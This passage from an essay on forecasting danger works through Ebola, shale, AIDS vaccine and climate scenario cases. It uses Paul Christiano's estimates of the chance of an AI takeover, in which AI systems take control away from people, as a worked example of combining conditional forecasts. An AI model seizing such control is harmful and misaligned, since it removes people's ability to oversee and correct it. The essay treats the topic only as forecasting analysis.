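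The European Environment Agency published a more systematic attempt in 2013. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts to find cases in which somebody claimed that regulators had acted on a false alarm about health or the environment. They found 88, most of them from four works, including Aaron Wildavsky's 1995 book and a 1998 collection of "unfounded health scares".

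The reviewers called a case a false positive only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
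| Critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 |
| The case was a trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, the reluctance to approve food irradiation, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a blight that came back much weaker.

These results count against the critics who supplied the cases, who were looking for needless alarms. Most of their examples turned out to be real or unresolved. But only 32 of the 88 cases ended in a clear verdict of real or false, so the share of alarms that proved false is better measured as 4 in 32, or one in eight, than as 4 in 88. The 11 alarms that led to no regulation include some that were surely mistaken, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. If all 11 were false, the proportion would be 15 in 43, or about a third.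 Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

They also concluded that false positives are rare compared with ignored warnings. The evidence for this is weaker, because the agency's earlier volume of case studies contained only ignored warnings. The volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. This suggests that such cases are rare, but comparing two hand-picked lists can't show how much more common one error is than the other.

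The review also doesn't show how often forecasters overlook responses, because it assessed whether hazards were real, not whether forecasts of their effects were correct. For example, it lists the destruction of the ozone layer as a real risk, but governments phased out most of the chemicals responsible. Someone who predicted in 1985 that the damage would keep growing for a century would have been wrong, even though the hazard was real.

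The swine flu case shows how to recognise a false alarm. American officials vaccinated 40 million of about 200 million people, then stopped, partly because some of those vaccinated developed a rare neurological disease. The virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. A partial campaign in one country could not have caused that, so the feared epidemic would not have happened even without the vaccinations. The same reasoning doesn't work for the year 2000 computer fault, because the patches were applied everywhere.

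### Shale drilling and the American energy outlook

Energy forecasts avoid much of this difficulty because they give quantities and dates. *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030*, which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) released in December 2005, projected that American crude oil output would rise from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2004 to a peak of 5.9 million in 2014, then fall to 4.6 million in 2030. It projected that natural gas output would grow slowly until 2019 and then decline.

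By 2005, companies in Texas were already selling gas from shale that had not previously been worth drilling. They extracted it by drilling sideways through the shale and cracking the rock with high-pressure water. The state's Barnett Shale yielded nearly half a trillion cubic feet that year, under 3 percent of national output and too little to change the trend.

| | Projection | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
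| Crude oil, 2014 (million barrels a day) | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Natural gas, 2012 (trillion cubic feet) | 19.1 | 24.1 |
| Natural gas, 2019 (trillion cubic feet) | 21.6 | 33.9 |

By 2019, American wells were producing 12.3 million barrels of crude a day, more than double the highest level that EIA had projected for any year. EIA had also expected imports of liquefied natural gas to rise about sevenfold by 2030, but the United States became a net exporter of gas in 2017.

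EIA's analysts had anticipated some growth from shale. The outlook's chapter *Increases in Natural Gas Use Are Moderated by High Prices* lists gas shales among the unconventional sources that would supply most of the growth in onshore production. But the analysts expected output from all these sources to rise only from 7.5 to 9.5 trillion cubic feet over 26 years. Even in a case where technology improved 50 percent faster than in the past, total gas output reached only 24.4 trillion cubic feet in 2030. Actual output came close to that in 2012. The same case added only 0.3 million barrels a day of oil in 2030.

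EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the higher-than-projected gas output to longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery of gas from each well. High energy prices do not explain the miss. They encouraged oil drilling, but gas prices were generally lower than EIA had projected. The report also stresses that EIA's projections assume unchanged laws and are not statements of what will happen. That is a fair defence where a new law changed the outcome, but most of the shale gains came from drilling technique.

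The analysts were slow to correct the error. EIA found that the 2006 edition's gas projection for 2013 was 19.3 percent too low. The 2010 edition, published when shale gas was already booming, was 22.2 percent too low for the same year.

The 2006 outlook also contained the opposite error. EIA expected a pipeline from Alaska to carry gas south by 2015, but nobody had built it by then. It also expected factories turning coal into liquid fuel to enter the market in 2011 and produce 760,000 barrels a day by 2030, but no such industry developed. The analysts had allowed for all three ways of adding supply but misjudged how much each would add.

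EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* compared projections with outcomes up to the mid-2000s and found that the agency had overestimated crude output about half the time, with an average error of about 5 percent. Someone who checked that record in 2006 would have found no consistent bias to correct. After that, shale pushed the errors in one direction for years.

### The AIDS vaccine

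On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and a way to grow the virus in bulk. In the statement, which McGinnis (1984), a senior health official, circulated to colleagues, Heckler said she hoped that a blood test would be widely available within about six months and that a vaccine would be "ready for testing in about two years".

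Later accounts often shorten Heckler's statement to a promise of a vaccine in two years. Even the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* records a hope that a vaccine could be "produced" by then. Heckler had spoken only of starting tests, and she was not far wrong about that. According to Clinical Trials Arena's *Key Milestones in HIV Vaccine Trials*, the first American trial opened in 1987 with 138 volunteers. But the official briefing paper for the day of her statement, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), said that the discovery "will lead to an effective vaccine". Anyone who relied on that paper to forecast widespread vaccination in the 1990s would have been badly wrong.

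The vaccine in the 1987 trial appeared safe but did not produce antibodies that could neutralise the virus. Researchers ran at least 35 more early-stage trials between 1988 and 2003. The best result in a large trial so far is about 31 percent protection, and two later large trials stopped early because the vaccines weren't working. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) reports that researchers are still working on a basic obstacle, which is that the immune system concentrates on the most conspicuous parts of the virus. Those parts vary so much that antibodies against one strain do little against others.

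In a passage that National History Day reproduces, Heckler later said that the two-year figure had come from Robert Gallo, who led the research, and called the figure "totally incorrect". She had asked the person who knew most about the virus, but who also had the most reason to be hopeful. Judith Randal, a journalist outside the project, gave a more accurate account at the time, writing in MIT Technology Review that only the wildest optimists expected a vaccine before the end of the decade.

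Researchers also had a medical reason for caution, because many successful vaccines imitate an infection from which most people recover. AIDS patients were not recovering, so there was no successful immune response to copy. Early tests of a genetically engineered hepatitis B vaccine, licensed in 1986, encouraged researchers to try the same approach against AIDS, but most adults with hepatitis B, unlike AIDS patients, clear the infection without treatment.

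The blood test reached the market in March 1985, about four months late, and blood banks quickly adopted it. From 1996, combinations of drugs sharply reduced deaths from AIDS in rich countries. Forecasters who had counted on the vaccine and ignored drug treatment would have expected too much from the vaccine and too little from the drugs.

### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

Many climate scenarios depend on *carbon removal*, a response that hardly exists yet. It means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. The method that modellers have used most is to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. In *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), Sabine Fuss and colleagues examined 116 scenarios, collected for the UN's climate panel, that gave a good chance of keeping warming below two degrees, and found that 101 relied on removal. In scenarios from the panel's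 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming, this plant-burning method removes up to 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050 and up to 16 billion by 2100.

Actual removal is far smaller. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a survey of the field, put all the newer methods at about 1.3 million tonnes a year, compared with about two billion for forests and other conventional methods. To reach even one billion tonnes by 2050, the newer methods would have to grow by about 28 percent a year for 27 years. Solar power has grown faster than that for two decades, so the target is conceivable. But solar companies sell electricity, which customers want anyway, while most buyers of carbon removal pay for it only because of a law, a subsidy or a voluntary pledge.

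The models included so much removal partly because they discount future costs. At 5 percent a year, a removal that will cost $200 in sixty years counts as only about $11 today, so a model that minimizes the cost of meeting a target selects it over an emissions cut that costs $50 now.

Modellers reply, correctly, that a scenario shows one way to meet a target and is not a forecast. The 116 scenarios are on the list because they met the target, so 101 out of 116 is not evidence that removal is likely. A government makes the mistake when it expects the later removal and cuts emissions less in the meantime. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters warned in *Science* in 2016 that if the removal then did not happen, the world would be committed to high temperatures. Most of the removal is due after 2050, so it is too early to say that it has failed, but it has started very slowly.

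### When a response arrives in time

In three of these cases, people facing the same problem at about the same time pursued one response that arrived and another that did not or has so far lagged. We can learn more from these pairs than from comparing cases as different as wheat and viruses.

U.S. shale gas production exceeded the projection, but the Alaska gas pipeline was never built. A shale company could drill one well, sell the gas, and apply what it learned to the next one a few months later, whereas the pipeline would have earned nothing until it was complete.

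The AIDS blood test worked because it only had to detect antibodies that patients were already making, and it was useful in the first blood bank that adopted it. A vaccine could not help anyone unless researchers first solved one hard biological problem.

Wind and solar power grew faster than EIA projected, which EIA attributes partly to falling costs and repeated extensions of tax credits. Carbon removal can also proceed in small steps, since every tonne helps, but few buyers pay for it.

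These pairs, together with the wheat and the year 2000 repairs, suggest four conditions that favour a timely response:

- **Early visible harm.** The people who can act see some of the damage before the worst of it arrives.
- **Separable fixes.** Each well, field or patched program helps without waiting for the rest.
- **Someone paid to act.** Whoever does the work earns money or avoids a loss by doing it.
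- **A lag shorter than the danger.** There is time to develop the response and put it into wide use before the harm is done.

| Response | Early visible harm | Separable fixes | Someone paid to act | Lag shorter than the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dwarf wheat | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Year 2000 repairs | few early failures, but a known date | mostly | yes | yes |
| Shale drilling | yes, as high prices | yes | yes | yes |
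| HIV blood test | yes | yes | yes | for later transfusions |
| AIDS vaccine | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carbon removal | partly | yes | hardly anyone | unknown |

AIDS was visibly killing thousands of people, and governments and companies paid for vaccine research for decades, but this was not enough to produce a vaccine. Money could not split the problem into parts that could be solved separately, or shorten the delay before a response. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a response still depends on a discovery that nobody has made, or only on more people using something that already works.

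The lag is also the easiest condition for forecasters to misjudge, because they can know it in advance only for familiar kinds of work. Drillers knew by 2005 how long a well took, but in 1984 nobody knew how long it would take to develop a vaccine against this kind of virus, so the estimate of two years was a guess.

Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* also lists conditions under which people fail to act. That list overlaps with this one but adds conflict and free-riding, in which each party leaves the burden to the others. Free-riding is one reason nobody may be paid to act.

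Neither list has passed a proper test. The four conditions come from only six responses, and anyone who knows the outcomes can easily find conditions that fit so few cases. They could also mislead in a new case, because a response that meets all four may still be too small, and a government can sometimes replace a missing buyer by paying for the work itself. The conditions help a forecaster decide which responses to examine closely, but the forecaster still has to estimate how much each response will deliver and when.

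### A sample that would measure the bias

To learn which way forecasters usually err, a researcher would have to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out. One way is to take every dated, numerical forecast, including the dull and correct ones, from a fixed set of publications, such as all the reports of ten agencies over thirty years. Warnings, such as the 2014 projection of Ebola cases, belong in a separate group.

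Someone who does not know the outcomes would then list the responses already in progress when each forecast was made, using only documents from before that date, and estimate what each response would deliver. This step is the most laborious and the most vulnerable to hindsight. Anyone who knows about the shale boom will notice the Barnett Shale in the records of 2005 and may overlook the plans for coal-to-liquids plants that were never built.

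The researcher could then compare the errors with the expected deliveries, as in the proposed test on old orders for ships and power stations. The same comparison can reveal whether forecasters trusted responses too much, because their forecasts of harm would be too low where they had allowed for large responses. Forecasters could often neglect responses in one field and trust them too much in another, and an average across all fields would hide both errors.

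If forecasts of harm are really too high 65 percent of the time, a researcher would need about 85 independent forecasts to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Successive editions of one outlook are not independent, so five editions of EIA's outlook that all underestimated shale are closer to one mistake than to five.

Nobody appears to have assembled a representative sample of forecasts about many kinds of danger that lists the responses in progress when each forecast was made. EIA's retrospective reviews come closest to being representative, because they score successive editions whether or not the projections became famous, but they cover only one country's energy and do not list the responses. Hansen and Tickner covered many kinds of danger but took their cases mainly from people who were looking for false alarms. Forecasters therefore have to base any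 adjustment to an estimate of danger on the responses in progress in that case.

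## Saying what a forecast assumes people will do

Before adjusting a forecast for responses in progress, we need to know which ones the forecaster has already counted. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an epidemic at 30 percent, and a vaccine is due next spring. Readers who don't know whether the 30 percent already allows for the vaccine could count it twice by lowering the estimate, or leave it out by accepting the estimate as it is. The first step is therefore to write down, next to the number, what the forecaster assumed people would do.

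Saying what a forecast assumes people will do matters most when others repeat its numbers. In the two cases below, the modellers stated their assumptions, but many people repeated the numbers without them.

### The Ebola projection of September 2014

By the end of August 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had reached 3,685 reported cases, most of them in Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 23 September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released a projection for those two countries, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. It used a spreadsheet model that sorted patients into three groups: those in hospitals or treatment units, those at home with precautions such as safe burial, and the majority, who were at home with no effective isolation.

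Cases were doubling about every 20 days, a rate that would multiply them by nearly fifty between the end of September 2014 and 20 January 2015. Assuming that nobody sent more help or changed their behaviour, the model projected 550,000 reported cases by that date. The modellers also estimated 2.5 actual cases for every reported one, which raised the figure to 1.4 million.

In other scenarios, the share of patients in treatment units rose from 10 to 70 percent over 90 days. When the increase began on 23 September, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day and fell below 300 a day by 20 January. Each month's delay roughly tripled the peak.

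The next table compares the projections that assumed no new action with the reported cases. The October figures for Liberia come from *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015), and the January count comes from the World Health Organization's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015).

| Place and date | Projected | Reported | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
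| Liberia, 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.1 |
| Liberia, 31 October | about 23,000 | 6,525 | 3.5 |
| Liberia and Sierra Leone, 20 January | about 550,000 | 19,140 (to 25 January) | 29 |

The model fitted the first weeks well, but its error grew as people had more time to act. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,616 reported cases, according to CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016).

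Much of the response had begun before CDC released the projection. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) describes how Liberia put one manager in charge of its Ebola response in late July and Médecins Sans Frontières opened a 120-bed treatment unit in the capital, Monrovia, in mid-August. On 21 September the World Health Organization handed over a clinic with 150 more beds, which overflowed within a day (WHO, *Liberia*). The United States had announced a much larger effort on 16 September, including 17 treatment centres with 100 beds each (MPR News, *Obama gives new details on America's effort to fight Ebola*, 2014), about 3,000 troops, and protection kits for 400,000 households (The White House, *FACT SHEET*).

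Around Monrovia, where about half of Liberia's cases occurred, the epidemic was already peaking. Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, found that teams collected the most bodies in the week of 15 September and treatment units admitted the most patients the week after. Both numbers then fell by more than half within about five weeks. The CDC modellers' data ended in late August, so they could not have seen this, but they could have counted the new beds.

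The most publicized response had little to do with the fall in Ebola cases. The US military built 11 treatment units in Liberia, which treated 28 patients in total. Nine never received a patient, according to a New York Times report cited in Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*, and cases had dropped sharply before the first one opened. Other American aid may well have helped, but a forecaster who had counted only those beds would have predicted the fall for the wrong reason. A forecaster should therefore specify which aid the forecast assumes and when it will arrive, rather than writing only "assumes international aid".

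Responses may not explain all of the gap. The projection for Liberia at the end of October was about 16,500 cases too high. Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units and safer care in the community had prevented about 9,100 cases since 23 September, a little over half of the difference. This estimate is shaky because they chose the share of patients in each kind of care to make the model fit the observed cases. Earlier action probably explains some of the rest. But Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, note that local outbreaks grew more slowly than exponentially almost from the start, even in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large intervention. Ebola spreads mainly within families and at burials, so it soon runs short of new people to infect, and frightened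 neighbours keep their distance. A model that assumed steady doubling would have projected too many cases even without aid.

CDC was open about its assumption. The paper said that as the promised measures took effect, the higher projections would "become very unlikely". CDC's *Questions and Answers* called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". Martin Meltzer, who led the study, said in Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*, "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong." Because the projection was a warning rather than a forecast, the low case count does not refute it. But The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* notes that the 1.4 million figure made the headlines.

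CDC published one scenario in which nobody did anything more and several in which isolation reached 70 percent of patients. These were not forecasts, because CDC didn't estimate how likely any of them was. The modellers acknowledged that they had not considered the logistics of reaching 70 percent. An official deciding how many nurses to train, for instance, could not learn from the paper how many cases to expect. Another scenario that included only the beds already open or under construction would have helped.

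### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a scenario of future greenhouse gas levels, used by climate scientists since 2011, in which the atmosphere traps an extra 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who designed it, assumed a population of 12 billion, slow progress in energy technology, very heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was one of four pathways for climate models to run. Its designers did not present it as the most likely, but many later studies and news reports called it "business as usual".

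"Business as usual" can describe a world in which governments adopt no climate policy, or one in which present policies and trends continue. The gap between the two widened as governments passed climate laws and clean energy became cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 85 percent between 2010 and 2020. Readers who took the phrase in the second sense were looking at a projection that left out both the laws and the falling costs.

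In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop calling the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". They thought researchers could keep using it if they labelled it an unlikely worst case. They wrote that reaching RCP8.5 would take a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, more than some estimates of all the coal that can be mined. They put warming by 2100 at around three degrees under current policies, compared with nearly five under RCP8.5. They also thought coal use had probably peaked in 2013. It has since reached new records, but by tonnage it is only about a tenth higher than in 2013.

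Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario in 2020, replying that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of RCP8.5 and that it was still the best match up to mid-century. They added that the scenarios leave out some natural feedbacks, such as carbon escaping from thawing soils, so greenhouse gases could reach high levels even if people emit less. In 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5's greenhouse gas levels at more than 35 percent, because long-run economic growth is so uncertain.

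The match with past emissions is weaker evidence than it sounds. The scenarios start from the same place and separate slowly, so fifteen years of emissions data are hardly enough to distinguish them, just as the Ebola model looked accurate in early September. Hausfather and Peters also answered that much of the match came from land-use emissions, while the outlook for fossil fuels was well below the scenario. The argument about feedbacks is better and is a good reason to study very high warming, but it doesn't justify calling the scenario's coal use the expected future.

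By 2021 the UN's climate panel considered the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the next generation of scenarios, for the model comparisons now beginning, with a lower upper limit on emissions. They judge the emissions of RCP8.5's successor implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent emissions. As of 2026, their set includes a lower "high" scenario, in which countries weaken their climate policies, and a "medium" one, in which current policies roughly continue. The designers now state what they assume governments do in each scenario, but they still don't assign probabilities.

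As with Ebola, it is hard to tell how much harm people prevented. Policies and cheap solar power lowered expected emissions, but the fivefold increase in coal use in RCP8.5 may never have been likely. Crediting climate policy with the entire difference between RCP8.5 and today's outlook overstates what policy achieved.

### Adding up over possible responses

A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that some stated event or action occurs. To turn several conditional forecasts into an overall one, multiply the chance of each response by the chance of harm if that response occurs, and add the results:

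P(harm) = P(R₁) × P(harm | R₁) + P(R₂) × P(harm | R₂) + …

The vertical bar means "given". The responses R₁, R₂ and so on must cover every possibility, including no response, and must not overlap.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a pair of estimates that fits this formula. He put the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems take control away from people, at 22 percent with realistic efforts to avoid it and at perhaps 50 percent with no policy effort. A reader who accepts both figures but thinks there is a one in five chance that nobody makes the effort would estimate the overall risk at 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.50, or about 28 percent. Other experts have given such pairs for biological attacks.

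But that calculation may count the same doubt twice. Christiano's 22 percent was an overall estimate, so it presumably already included the chance that efforts would be weak. The next table shows one way to arrive at 22 percent. The 50 percent in it is Christiano's, and the other inputs are invented.

| Effort to prevent takeover | Chance of this effort | Chance of takeover given it | Contribution |
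| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardly any | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Strong | 30% | 7% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 22% |

Two people could agree on every figure in the third column and still give very different totals. Someone certain of a strong effort would say 7 percent, and someone certain of hardly any effort would say 50 percent. If they published only those totals, readers would assume they disagreed about the technology.

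Christiano objected to part of this exercise because it is hard to say what "no policy effort whatsoever" means, or to separate government regulation from voluntary measures. A company might prevent a takeover simply by making a good product, or because its staff are modestly concerned. Christiano thought that "no effort" was not a fully coherent condition, and the estimate depended heavily on its meaning. If nobody made any effort into the indefinite future, it rose to perhaps 80 or 90 percent. Both estimates in a pair have to describe the same outcome, and Christiano also corrected the original pair. The 50 percent applied more properly to takeover by AI systems that humans had built, and the matching estimate with realistic effort was 15 percent, not 22.

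The person Christiano was answering had suggested 95 percent, but turned out to be assuming that whatever people tried would be insufficient, not that they would try nothing. Under that assumption, takeover is close to certain by definition. The two disagreed about how hard the problem was, but comparing 50 percent with 95 percent exaggerated their disagreement.

A condition is easier to interpret if it keeps people's responses as they were on a stated date than if it assumes they don't respond at all. The CDC's projection, for example, assumed that a patient's chance of going to a treatment unit would stay as it was in August 2014. Someone forecasting AI could assume that governments pass no new laws after 1 January 2027 and that companies spend the same share of their budgets on safety as they do now. People can agree on what that world would look like, even though it may be unlikely.

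Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about whether a response works, because people tend to act when the danger is greatest. Suppose that a danger is equally likely to be serious or mild, and that effort halves the risk of harm, from 80 to 40 percent if the danger is serious and from 10 to 5 percent if it is mild. People make the effort in nine out of ten serious cases but only one in ten mild ones. Harm then occurs in 37 percent of the cases with effort and 17 percent of those without. Combined, these figures still give the correct overall risk, about 27 percent. But anyone who attributes the difference between them to effort will conclude that effort doubles the risk. A minister deciding whether to act needs to compare the risk with and without action for the same danger.

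### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sometimes a forecast itself leads people to act, as the CDC modellers think their Ebola forecast did. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the estimates, and that by March 2015 ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. Rivers (2014) made a similar argument in *Ebola* in defence of the epidemic's modellers.

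The timing supports only part of this claim. President Obama announced the American effort a week before CDC published its estimates, although officials may have seen them earlier. Cases around Monrovia peaked at about the time of publication, before any new aid could have slowed them. The projection may have helped Sierra Leone more, because the response there started later.

The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the dilemma this creates for climate scientists. If they predict severe damage, governments cut emissions and the damage is smaller than predicted. If they assume those cuts in their prediction, it sounds less alarming and governments may cut less.

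Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be accurate even if people change their behaviour in response to it. Some of their contemporaries had argued that such reactions make social events unpredictable. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that a forecaster who knows how people will react can include the reaction in the forecast. A forecast that comes true after everyone has reacted to it is called a *fixed point*. One always exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and doesn't jump as the forecast changes. In the same year Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election forecasts that sway voters.

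Suppose that publishing a probability p makes the true risk

r = 0.6 − 0.5p

Suppose people respond to a published forecast p in a way that makes the actual risk r = 0.6 − 0.5p. If the forecast is zero, the risk is 60 percent. A forecaster who ignores the reaction publishes 60 percent, people act, and the risk falls to 30 percent. If the forecaster then revises the forecast to 30 percent, people are reassured and the risk rises to 45 percent. The forecast is accurate when p equals r. Solving p = 0.6 − 0.5p gives p = 0.4, so the forecaster should publish 40 percent.

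In this example the forecaster could also reach 40 percent by trial and error. Publishing each new risk as the next forecast gives 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and then 41.25 percent, getting closer to 40 each time. This works because a one-point change in the forecast changes the risk by only half a point, so each error is half the size of the last.

If people react more strongly, the fixed point can be unstable. Suppose the risk is 0.9 − 1.25p, or zero where that would be negative. The fixed point is again 40 percent, but starting from 50 percent, the next forecasts are 27.5, 56, 20 and 64, and the errors keep growing until the forecasts alternate between zero and 90. A forecaster who knows the formula can publish 40 straight away. Without the formula, a forecaster can move only halfway towards each new risk, which brings the forecast from 50 to within a point of 40 in two steps.

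In some cases, no single forecast would stay accurate once people responded to it. Suppose a government acts only when the published risk is at least 30 percent, and its action cuts the risk from 50 to 10 percent. Any forecast below 30 percent is too low, because the government doesn't act and the risk stays at 50 percent. Any forecast of 30 percent or more is too high, because the government acts and the risk falls to 10 percent. The forecaster can still publish two accurate conditional forecasts, 50 percent if the government does not act and 10 percent if it does.

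All this requires knowing how people will react, and nobody had a formula for how donors would respond to an Ebola projection. But even a rough guess helps. In the first example, suppose a forecaster thinks each point of forecast lowers the risk by 0.2 points, when it actually lowers it by 0.5. The forecaster publishes 50 percent, and the true risk is 35 percent. The error is 15 points, half what it would have been if the forecaster had ignored the reaction.

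Computer scientists study the same problem as *performative prediction*, a term Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues introduced in 2020. They had in mind systems such as a bank's model of loan defaults. If the model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains the model on data it helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. For someone who publishes a single probability and is scored by squared error, their condition is the one above, that a one-point change in the forecast moves the risk by less than a point. A bank can learn from thousands of loans, but nobody can learn by trial and error how the world responds to forecasts of a disaster that happens at most once.

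They also distinguished a stable prediction from the one that scores best. In the example with r = 0.6 − 0.5p, a forecaster who wants the lowest expected squared error should publish 42.5 percent rather than the accurate 40. Publishing the higher figure lowers the risk to just under 39 percent, and an outcome further from fifty-fifty is slightly easier to predict. The difference is tiny here, but Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that when forecasts affect the outcome, the usual scoring rules do not generally make forecasters report what they believe. A tournament that pays for accuracy could therefore reward slight exaggeration if its forecasts affect policy.

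A stronger temptation is to exaggerate for the public good. If publishing a risk of 40 percent leaves it at 40, while publishing 60 prompts action that lowers it to 30, a forecaster who cares more about preventing the disaster than about being right might publish 60. This works only as long as people believe the forecaster, and they will start to discount such forecasts after seeing several fail. A conditional forecast such as "60 percent if nobody acts" avoids this problem because it is alarming and can be true whatever people do next.

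### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, may also affect what they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, calls this *reflexivity*. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can bring it closer by attracting money and talent, while forecasts of a long wait can reduce investment.

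Their main example is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not match it. Sarma and colleagues think such a shared target can be useful, for instance in timing safety research or new regulation. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles, so the two groups may make the same errors. Sarma and colleagues do not measure how much AGI forecasts have changed investment, and the effect can't be inferred from Moore's Law, since chipmakers had other reasons to improve their chips.

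More than one forecast of the same event can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that investors will pay for the largest computing projects only if the published chance of AGI by some date is at least 50 percent. The chance is 20 percent without those projects and 70 percent with them. A published forecast of either 20 or 70 percent would then be accurate, so the forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. A forecast of early AGI could also bring AGI sooner by attracting investors, but make it safer by prompting governments to prepare. Forecasters should therefore estimate the effect on arrival separately from the effect on danger.

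Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. They point out that officials who are given only a 20 percent probability learn little about whether anything they do would change it.

### What to publish

A forecaster should put the overall probability first, because others are most likely to copy it. The main conditional forecasts should come next, with the probability of each condition. A stranger should be able to check afterwards whether a condition was met, so "70 percent of patients in isolation by late December" is better than "a strong response". The forecaster should also state the date up to which the forecast counts responses, and whether it allows for people's reaction to the forecast itself. If no probability would stay correct once people reacted to it, or the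 forecaster cannot estimate the reaction, the forecaster should give an overall probability that assumes nobody reacts to the forecast, and state that assumption. The forecaster should end with the figure that assumes nobody does anything more, and note how likely that is.

CDC could have published something like the following in September 2014. The 550,000 and the judgement that it was very unlikely come from its own paper, and the probabilities are invented to show the form:

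> We put the chance of more than 50,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 at about 15 percent. We think there is a 70 percent chance that at least 70 percent of patients will be in safe isolation by late December. The chance of more than 50,000 cases is 2 percent if that happens and 45 percent if it doesn't. We counted treatment beds open or under construction on 23 September, and half of those promised by that date. We did not allow for any further aid that this forecast may prompt. If aid and behaviour stayed as they were in August, there would be about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January, but we consider that very unlikely.

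## Listing the responses in progress and estimating what each will deliver

Once forecasters have said which responses they counted, they or their readers can look for any that were left out. They can list everything already under way against the danger and estimate how much each response will have achieved by the date of the forecast.

### Where responses show up early

Most responses leave records before they change any outcome, because someone has to pay for them, test them or get permission for them. In 1968 the useful records were of seed orders and acres sown. Forecasters of other dangers can look in the following places.

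| Record | What a forecaster can learn from it | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research grants | who is working on the problem, often years before a product | whether anything will come of it |
| Patents | designs that somebody thought worth protecting | whether anyone will build them |
| Trial registries | what people are testing, and when they plan to finish | the result, and the real finishing date |
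| Pilot projects | the effect in a few places | whether it will be as large elsewhere |
| Budgets | the money set aside for a given year | whether the agency will spend it on time |
| Order books | quantities and delivery dates | cancellations and delays |
| Laws with a future start date | who must comply, and from when | postponement and weak enforcement |

Listing the responses in progress takes more than one record. In February 2020 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, began listing vaccines against COVID-19. It combined the World Health Organization (WHO) list with proposals from developers, conversations with them, databases of trials and funders, scientific papers and press reports. By 8 April it had found 115 candidates, but it could confirm only 78 as active. Five of the 78 had reached human trials. WHO's *DRAFT landscape of COVID-19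 candidate vaccines* (2020), dated 20 April, listed 76 candidates, five of them in human trials.

Lists of responses in progress go out of date quickly. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020), a study for the think tank Center for Global Development, counted 235 vaccine candidates in September. It also recorded each developer's size, outside funding and advance orders, which turned out to matter far more than the number of candidates.

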